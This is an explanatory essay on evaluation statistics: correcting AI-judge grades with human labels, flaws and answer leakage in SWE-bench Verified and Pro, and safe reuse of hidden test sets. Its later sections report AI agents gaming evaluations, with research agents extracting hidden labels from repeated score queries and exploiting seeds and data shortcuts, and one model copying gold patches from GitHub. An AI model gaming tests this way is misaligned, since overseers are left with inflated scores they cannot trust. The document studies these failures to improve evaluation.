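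*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. It subtracts the judge's average error on the human-graded outputs:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the human-graded outputs − human rate on the same outputs).

Suppose the random 200 happen to include unusually many correct explanations. The investigators pass 87% of them and the judge passes 82%, so the judge is 5 points too harsh on this sample. The company adds 5 points to the judge's 80% pass rate on the full 10,000 and gets 85%. The human grades alone would have given 87%. The judge's higher pass rate on the 200 than on the full 10,000 shows that the sample is a little too good, and PPI uses that difference to remove part of the sampling error.

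### What the judge adds to 200 human grades

The company could also ignore the judge and report the investigators' pass rate. When the true rate is 83.3%, a pass rate estimated from 200 human grades has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the judge is useful only if it brings the error below that. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the error of each method. The table shows the resulting errors for the judge above and for a better one.

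| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| PPI | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| PPI with a tuned weight | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |

Both judges pass exactly 80% of the explanations, so the company couldn't tell which one it had without human grades.

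With the weaker judge, PPI gains almost nothing. The judge disagrees with the investigators on 13.3% of explanations, close to the 16.7% that the investigators fail, so averaging its errors over 200 explanations is about as noisy as averaging the human grades. The better judge disagrees on only 5%, so its average error can be estimated much more precisely. The first correction does worse because it divides all the noise by *J*, which is 0.6 for the weaker judge, and because only about 33 of the 200 explanations are wrong and can be used to estimate the judge's specificity.

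The last row uses a refinement called PPI++. It takes the human pass rate and adds the difference between the judge's pass rate on all outputs and its pass rate on the human-graded ones, multiplied by a weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 gives human grading alone. The best weight for the weaker judge is about 0.51. Chen and colleagues prove that with pass-or-fail grades and a large random sample, no standard method has a smaller error than PPI++ with the best weight.

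Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as the number of human grades that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective grades = *m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*)),

where *m* is the number of human grades, *N* is the number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. For the weaker judge, ρ² is 0.31, so 200 human grades are worth 288. For the better one, ρ² is 0.70 and they are worth about 640. Running the weaker judge on a million explanations instead of 10,000 would raise 288 only to 291. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes human grades go about one and a half times as far, and advises against using the judge at all below 0.2.

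### Tests on simulated and real grades

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as the weaker judge above, using 1,000 outputs to grade and 200 human labels. They tried 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. Intervals based on the raw grades almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's mistakes cancelled out. Intervals corrected for the judge's sensitivity and specificity contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

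They then estimated how often six older chatbots won on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and corrected it with human votes on a random tenth of the comparisons. The correction moved the average error close to zero for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

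Correcting a good judge with too few labels can make a ranking worse. Using GPT-4.1's raw grades, Lee and colleagues put the six chatbots in the right order in 86% of their trials. After correction with a tenth of the human votes, that fell to 46%, because the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed. Correction with 40% of the votes raised the figure from 61% to 75%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw grades never gave the right order, but the corrected grades did in 37% of trials.

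None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for this correction to beat human grading with the same number of labels. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% on both, even in the most favourable case, where it has unlimited outputs to grade and the true rate is 50%. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

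Chen and colleagues compared the methods on newer Chatbot Arena votes, in which Claude Opus 4 (2025) faced three other models. They had 414 to 494 votes for each pairing and used a random tenth as human labels. The judges were poor, with a *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. Raw grades gave 90% intervals that in some cases never contained the true win rate. The other methods' intervals were reliable but differed greatly in width:

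| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 96 points wide rules out almost nothing. Even in the best result, judges this weak apparently added nothing, since the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) gives a stronger example, from online shopping. It estimated what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With human labels for 30 searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding grades by Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for 60,000 other searches reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would have given. Grading 3,000 searches would have worked nearly as well.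 In a live search system, 100 human-labelled searches and 8,400 AI-graded ones were enough to rank three versions correctly. The uncorrected AI grades couldn't separate the versions because the judge overrated them all. In a trial with real customers, the top-ranked version raised daily sales by about 4%.

### Labels from one model, grades for another

PPI works only if the human-graded outputs resemble the rest. Suppose the investigators deliberately grade 100 correct and 100 wrong explanations. The judge passes 60% of these and the investigators pass 50%, so the judge's pass rate looks 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from 80% gives 70%, but the true rate is 83.3%. The correction that uses sensitivity and specificity still gives 83.3%, because those two rates don't depend on how many of the explanations are correct. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

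A developer could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on one model's outputs, and use them to correct the judge's grades for every later model. This method, called shared calibration, seems to save a great deal of labelling, but it assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared calibration can fail badly.

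Fiedler had two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. A larger model, Mistral Large, read the reasoning for each answer without the final choice and judged whether it led to the correct choice. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. For shared calibration, Fiedler used correct labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were a company's current model and Gemma a possible replacement.

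| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
| Raw judged accuracy | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's labels | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| PPI++ with labels for both models | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

Gemma was the better model, but with the shared correction it appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. A company that trusted this result would have confidently rejected Gemma.

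When two models share the same sensitivity and specificity, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by *J*. For Qwen's answers *J* was 0.38, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. As long as *J* is positive, shared calibration can only enlarge the raw difference, not reverse its sign.

For the model without labels, the bias is

( θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity ) / *J*,

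where θ is that model's true accuracy, each difference is its own value minus the labelled model's, and *J* comes from the labelled model. For Gemma this comes to about −46 points, most of the 52-point error in its corrected accuracy. The rest came from sampling.

Measuring the judge separately on each model removed the confident mistake but took twice as many labels. The estimated difference, −0.2 points with an interval from −64 to +53, was too imprecise to be useful because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ did better with no more labels than shared calibration, split evenly between the models. It got the sign right but exaggerated the difference, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true difference of 4.8. Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate when a judge is this poor. The set-up may have made the judge look worse than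 usual, since an answer with thin reasoning could still be right.

Checking whether the judge treats the models differently helps, but a comparison can pass that check and still be wrong. On maths questions the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in *J* between them was small enough to be chance. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these figures are poor instead of choosing the method that gives the most convenient answer.

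The company would face the same problem if it replaced its fraud model with one that wrote shorter explanations. Many AI judges favour long answers, so a correction based on the old human grades would make the new model look worse than it was. Each new model therefore needs some human grades of its own.

### How many labels, and when the intervals fail

Arawjo's software does not report corrected results unless each model or condition in a comparison has at least 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. These are minimums for a valid correction, and a precise one can require many more. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a 95% interval 10 points wide required about 200 labels.

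The outputs that humans grade must be a random sample. They must also be separate from the outputs used to improve the judge's instructions, so that the judge isn't fitted to the grades used to correct it.

The bootstrap, a popular way to compute intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, is also unreliable with small samples. In one of Arawjo's tests with 20 items, a common version gave 95% intervals that contained the true difference only 88% of the time. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. If the judge matches all 30 human grades, PPI estimates the judge's error as exactly zero with no uncertainty, just as the standard formula does after a test without failures. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements for each condition, one in each direction.

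Researchers often skip the correction because their judge agrees well with people. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Arawjo's simulations, some biased judges with a kappa of 0.81 on pass-or-fail grades led to false findings about 37% of the time. On scales from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9. A judge with a small but consistent bias agrees with people most of the time, but over thousands of grades that bias can easily produce a statistically significant difference where no real one exists.

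Arawjo demonstrated this with 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. On 30 essays per topic, the average of six AI judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement". Yet the judges' raw scores differed between topics by an amount that chance alone would produce about once in 5,000 studies, because the judges scored essays on one topic slightly too high and those on another slightly too low. After a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant. Across 300 random choices of the 30 essays per topic, the corrected analysis found a false difference 3.7% of the time, the same rate as with human scores alone.

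### When the graders disagree

Both corrections treat the human grade as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that graders either agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements.

Suppose 83.3% of explanations are correct, but the investigators wrongly fail 5% of the correct ones and wrongly pass 5% of the incorrect ones. They will pass 80% overall, and PPI's estimate will also approach 80%. Even if the AI judge were perfect and passed 83.3%, PPI would lower that correct figure by about 3.3 points to match the investigators' labels.

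Disagreement is common where grading requires judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. Two other papers compared a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other:

| Paper | What they graded | Kappa, judge and human | Kappa, two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
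| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) | What a model does with its claim when a user disagrees | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Whether a reply breaks a given rule | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Kappa doesn't show whether disagreements lean in one direction, so it isn't enough to conclude that these judges are as good as another person. A judge that is always too lenient will still be too lenient over 10,000 outputs, whereas people's mistakes partly average out if they are random. A kappa of 0.54 between experts also suggests that the categories themselves are unclear, in which case a low score for the judge may be a poor measure of its quality.

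When only one person grades the answers, a disagreement between that person and an AI judge doesn't show which of them is wrong. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), one person graded 200 answers to questions about medical images and accepted 52.5% of them. Three AI judges accepted 50.0%, 54.5% and 59.5%. The paper calls a judge that disagrees with this grader "differently calibrated rather than demonstrably wrong".

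A majority vote helps if the graders' mistakes are independent. If three investigators each make mistakes on 5% of explanations, their majority is wrong on 0.7%, and the measured pass rate rises from 80% to 82.9%. This takes three times as much work, and it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that all three share. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used majority labels from three people to check a judge that looks for sycophancy (inappropriate agreement with the user). The judge caught all 131 cases that the majority had identified, but it also flagged some that they hadn't. Each pair of graders agreed on 91% to 97% of items after discussing their differences, so these figures don't show how often independent graders would agree.

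Sometimes careful graders disagree because there is no single right answer. Arawjo recommends adding a judge only when people can reach substantial agreement with each other, and grading everything by hand otherwise. Lee and colleagues suggest that evaluators may then have to estimate the distribution of human judgements. For example, if three of five investigators would pass an explanation, its human grade could be 0.6. PPI works unchanged with such grades because it only averages them, but sensitivity and specificity are undefined until someone decides whether 0.6 counts as correct.

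## SWE-bench Verified and the limits of expert checking

One remedy for unreliable graders is to have several experts check every item and keep only the items they all accept. In 2024 OpenAI did this with SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding agents, and called the result SWE-bench Verified. AI companies quoted their scores on it when launching new models. In 2026 OpenAI audited the set and stopped reporting scores on it, though Anthropic continued to.

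### Three reviewers for every problem

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a *patch*, a change to the code that solves the problem. Some hidden tests then check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The tests come from the project's own solution, known as the gold patch.

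The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular solution, so the tests can reject others that work equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a bug report about a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass, a patch must display a warning in the exact words the developers chose during a discussion the agent can't see.

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Its own engineers first labelled 50 problems carefully and used them to test the applicants, so the benchmark depended on a small trusted set. Three developers then rated each problem from 0 (no fault) to 3 on whether its description was clear enough and, separately, on whether its tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either count or reported another major fault.

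The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% in total, which left about 540. It selected 500 of these by including as many of the hardest as it could and choosing the rest at random. GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, solved 33.2% of the 500, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

OpenAI used SWE-bench scores in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. The ability to complete software tasks independently was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of several tests of that ability. Unfair tests make a model look less capable than it is, so a model might reach a risk level without the company noticing.

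### The flaws that got through

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the problems were the cause of the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

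In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't ask for. One of these problems came from a patch that fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

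The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The table shows how many of a model's failures the flawed problems could explain at different scores.

| Score | Problems failed | Largest share the 82 flawed problems could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 33.2% (August 2024) | 334 | 25% |
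| 74.9% (August 2025) | about 126 | 65% |
| 80.9% (February 2026) | about 96 | 86% |

The benchmark had these flaws from the start, but they mattered less while models were also failing most of the fair problems. As models improve, mistakes in the benchmark cause a growing share of their failures.

These are upper limits, because some flawed problems can still be solved. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If the best model also passed 31 of the 82, flaws would explain only about half of its failures.

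The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed. But 16.4% is probably too low, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. o3 regularly passed those, so their tests accept at least one solution, but the tests could still reject other valid solutions or accept wrong ones.

Many flaws got past three reviewers, even though any one of them could remove a problem, partly because most of the original problems were bad. The reviewers removed about 1,160 problems and kept about 540. If 16.4% of those they kept were flawed, they missed about 88. Even if every problem they removed was flawed, they caught 93% of the flawed problems and still produced a set in which one problem in six was flawed. Judging whether a test is fair is also hard, because it means imagining every reasonable solution to a problem, often in an unfamiliar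 project.

### Estimates for the whole set

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used AI judges to look for overly strict tests in all 500 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each description and its tests, and a problem counted as flawed only if both judges flagged it. By this rule, 23% of the problems were flawed. On problems with known answers, the pair had caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The usual correction for these error rates lowers the estimate to about 22.5%. The true rate may be further from 23% than this suggests, because the known answers came from clear cases on which human reviewers had agreed.

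Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the tests on the flagged problems. Of 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% then passed. That would raise the scores of the 30 best entries on the public leaderboard by about 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of these patches were probably wrong, because 29% of the failed patches also passed when Claude had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite the SWE-ABS project, whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries. All 30 entries changed rank. As with an AI judge, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can partly cancel out in the overall score.

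Other coding datasets have similar problems. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training dataset. Two AI auditors agreed that the tests wrongly rejected a reasonable solution in 963 of 2,265 problems, or 43%. For each one, the auditors had to produce a patch that failed the tests, which is stronger evidence than an opinion about them, but AI models still judged whether the patch was reasonable. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit. Mistakes in a training set do a different kind of harm, because they can penalise a model for correct work.

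### Wrong answers and leaked answers

An unfair test is a kind of wrong label, because it marks a correct solution as a failure. Maintainers can fix a wrong label and regrade the old patches. A leaked label can be correct, but the model has already seen it. Repairing the problem doesn't remove the solution from the model's memory, so a leaked problem usually needs replacing.

SWE-bench's problems and gold patches are public, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen them. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the gold patch, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the gold patch or word-for-word details of the description. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's ID.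 The audit proves that the models remembered some problems, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect more directly by revealing each problem description to a model piece by piece, without any code. Every model tested produced specific details it hadn't been given, such as which files needed changing, for more than 65% of the problems, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18%.

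They then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, rewording the descriptions, and reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise had no such effect on problems newer than the models, so it probably didn't make the problems harder in themselves. But the drop includes the loss of general familiarity with well-known projects, which is different from remembering a solution.

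Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public answers make the benchmark invalid. Early models scored close to zero although the answers were already online, so training on them was evidently not enough to score well. This is a good reason not to dismiss every high score, but later models may remember more of the answers.

Leaks and wrong labels can also hide each other. In one problem, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it after recalling in its written reasoning that the real project had added this setting at about that time. A programmer who had never seen the project's later versions would probably have failed, so problems like this partly test memory as well as programming skill.

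Two months after the audit, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, about ten points above the supposed ceiling of 83.6%. The model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed problems. According to *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report, another Claude model estimated how likely it was that each solution came from memory. The new model kept its lead when suspicious solutions were excluded, whatever the cut-off. So copying a remembered patch probably doesn't explain the gain, but a filter like this could easily miss a model that remembers only the name of a setting. Models may also have become better at guessing what a project's developers would do, which is a real skill but not quite the one the benchmark was meant to measure.

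### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made by the data company Scale AI that experts had also checked. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three stages of human work: building the software environments, rewriting the problem descriptions to include missing requirements, and checking the tests. The 731 public problems come from projects whose licences restrict reuse of the code, which Scale hoped would discourage companies from training on them.

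The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outsider posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random problems that relied partly on Claude's analysis. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requirements in the description. In one problem, the task was to implement an "is not one of" operator, but the tests wrongly required it to return "false" for a number that was not in the list.

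OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 problems. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged problems in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each problem several times, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each problem, forming an opinion before they looked at the AI analysis, and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

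In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

These percentages are shares of all the public problems, unlike the 59.4% from the earlier audit. They leave out any broken problems the filter missed. But the engineers saw only problems the filter had flagged, so there is no way to tell how often they would have called an ordinary problem broken. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the public set for strict tests alone, though nobody has measured how often those judges wrongly flag sound problems in SWE-bench Pro.

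Scale AI replied in October with a revised version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 problems and discarded 89, together 66% of the set. About half of the changes were to the grading software or environment. Excluding those and miscellaneous edits, 212 problems (29%) had faulty descriptions or tests, which is close to OpenAI's 30%.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 problems that AI audits had flagged, about two hours each. They kept a rewritten description only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original nor the gold patch, could use it to write a solution that passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than asking reviewers whether a valid solution would pass, because it tests an actual solution. But it can't show that every valid solution would pass, or that wrong ones would fail.

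Strong AI models also helped to find flaws. When Dan and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, they found 39 suspect problems that a comparison of descriptions and tests had missed. Some flaws show up only when the tests reject a reasonable solution. However, this method is more likely to find problems unfair to those two models than problems unfair to others. Claude Opus 5 then came first on the revised benchmark with 99.4%, but its lead over the next few models is too small to mean much in any case.

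Version 2 also cuts off access to the solutions on GitHub during the test. One model with internet access had copied gold patches from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the problems it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. But the solutions are still older than the models, so the models may have learned them in training.

### Who checks, and who can check again

The organisations that ran these reviews also recruited the experts, and most had an interest in the scores.

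| Review | Who ran it | Interest in the scores | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | OpenAI, with SWE-bench's creators | Its models take the test | Every reviewer's ratings and the instructions |
| Audits of Verified and Pro, 2026 | OpenAI | Its models take the test | The findings and some examples |
| SWE-bench Pro V2, 2026 | Scale AI and Reflection AI | Scale made the benchmark | The revised problems |
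| AI judges, 2026 | Aggarwal and Hu, Purdue University | None apparent | Code and data |

OpenAI was in an especially awkward position in July. It published the audit of SWE-bench Pro in the same week that it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Its GPT-5.4 had scored 57.7% on that benchmark, against 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index in June, OpenAI's coding agent rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook one of Anthropic's. OpenAI had been winding down its business with Scale AI since at least 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

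The audit may still be right. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark only five months earlier, and both Scale's repairs and the Purdue study support a figure of around 30%. But those comparisons were possible only because the problems were public. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing its conclusions without saying which problems it had judged broken. Without that list, nobody can recheck the 82 problems or exclude them from a model's score. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, hidden requirements and checks for leaks, along with a separate score for any cleaner subset.

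OpenAI was more open in 2024, when it published all the reviewers' ratings. This allowed Aggarwal and Hu to use them two years later to test their AI judges. SWE-bench Verified also remains in use, and *TestJack* (October 2026) still calls it the de facto standard for evaluating coding agents.

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets models learn the answers. SWE-bench Pro has another 1,134 problems that Scale AI keeps private, and the public audits can't show how many of those are broken. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a newer benchmark, has experts write original problems instead of taking them from existing projects, and keeps 76 of its 100 problems private. Outsiders can inspect the other 24 but have to trust that the private ones are just as good.

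## A hidden test set under repeated queries

Even a private test set can leak, because every score it returns reveals a little about the answers. Someone who can request hundreds of scores may learn enough to do well without getting better at the task, and AI agents that do research on their own can easily request that many.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training. The weak teacher model had half a billion parameters and the strong student four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but could read the other agents' findings and code.

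The team removed all correct labels for both the training and test data from the sandboxes. To score a method, an agent sent its test predictions to a remote server. The server compared them with the hidden labels and returned only the PGR, the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the method had closed.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

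The agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between models rather than to measure the final one. The 0.97 is therefore the best score on data that the agents had been checking their work against throughout.

### How the scores gave away labels

PGR is accuracy on a different scale, because the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling are fixed. On a test of 1,000 questions where the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, one more correct answer raises PGR by 0.005. If two submissions differ in a single answer, the one with the higher score has that answer right, so comparing their scores reveals a hidden label. The agents used this to find the labels of the five examples they were least sure about.

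Five labels could change the PGR by at most 0.025 in this example, but an agent doesn't have to stop at five. An exact score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry up to about ten bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no labels. In principle, then, some labels are certain to remain unknown only for the first 100 or so submissions.

Agents also exploited chance. Training involves random choices determined by a number called the seed, so the same method produces slightly different models with different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the highest-scoring model, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.

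Other shortcuts came from the data. On maths problems, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or guessed which model had written each one and judged it by that model's track record. Some of these shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source or difficulty level, so testing on those questions did not expose them. The researchers had predicted none of the shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, adds that the team disqualified the entries it caught using shortcuts.

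Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, about ten over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks again.

### What still worked on new data

Labels extracted from the chat test are useless on a different dataset, so the team tried two of the agents' best methods on maths and coding. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice what the researchers' own methods had achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

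This is good evidence that the best method was a real improvement. The new scores may still be slightly too high, because the team allowed changes to the methods' settings on the new datasets, though not to the methods themselves.

A test on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its own products, was less successful. The method improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its shorter account, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, while another had reached 0.97. The tested method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and uses the student's predictions to correct the labels. Those predictions were too weak on the new data, possibly because the team had asked for them in only one simple way. The result is therefore little evidence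 of how the 0.97 method would have done.

### The best of many scores

Suppose someone answers a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin for each one. The standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. One submission will probably score close to 50%, but the best of 800 such submissions will score about 55%, which is 3.2 standard errors higher.

Someone who uses the scores to build a new submission can do much better. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses a simple method in which the participant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The submissions that are kept agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The table shows the expected results on 1,000 questions.

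| Random submissions | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 800 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

For *k* submissions and *n* questions, the best single score exceeds true performance by order √(log *k* / *n*), while the vote's score exceeds it by order √(*k*/*n*). The vote is a case of *adaptive* reuse, in which earlier scores on the test determine what someone submits next. The usual corrections for trying many models don't cover adaptive reuse because they assume the models were fixed in advance.

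The danger is smaller in ordinary research than with random guessing, because good models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Their scores rise and fall together, so the luckiest one stands out less. But the effect can still matter for a small test. If the company tries 20 versions of its fraud model that are all 90% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated, the best will score about 93% on its 300 checked messages.

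### The reusable holdout

A developer can avoid the problem by collecting a new test set whenever the old one has influenced the models, but expert labels are expensive. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how one test set, or *holdout*, can safely answer many more questions. The analyst can use a separate training set freely, but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model that the analyst submits, the algorithm does the following:

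1. It measures the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 4 percentage points with some random noise added, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

As long as the model doesn't overfit, the analyst learns only that its training accuracy is roughly right. When it does overfit, the noise protects individual labels. Changing one label in the holdout barely changes the probability of any answer, so comparing two scores no longer reveals that label. This property is called differential privacy, which researchers first developed to protect personal data.

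Dwork and colleagues showed the danger with a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst picked numbers that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to pick the numbers. With Thresholdout, the classifier's accuracy on the holdout stayed near 50%, and the reported figure was off by up to 4 points. In a second test, 20 of the numbers contained some real information about the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier with Thresholdout.

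Thresholdout has three costs. The answers are less precise, the budget can run out, and the holdout has to be larger. For *m* submissions, of which at most *B* overfit, the theorem guarantees that all answers are within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β if the holdout has on the order of

*B* ln(*m*/β) / τ²

examples. A second bound replaces *B* with roughly √*B*. The number of submissions matters little, because only its logarithm appears, but each allowance for overfitting is expensive.

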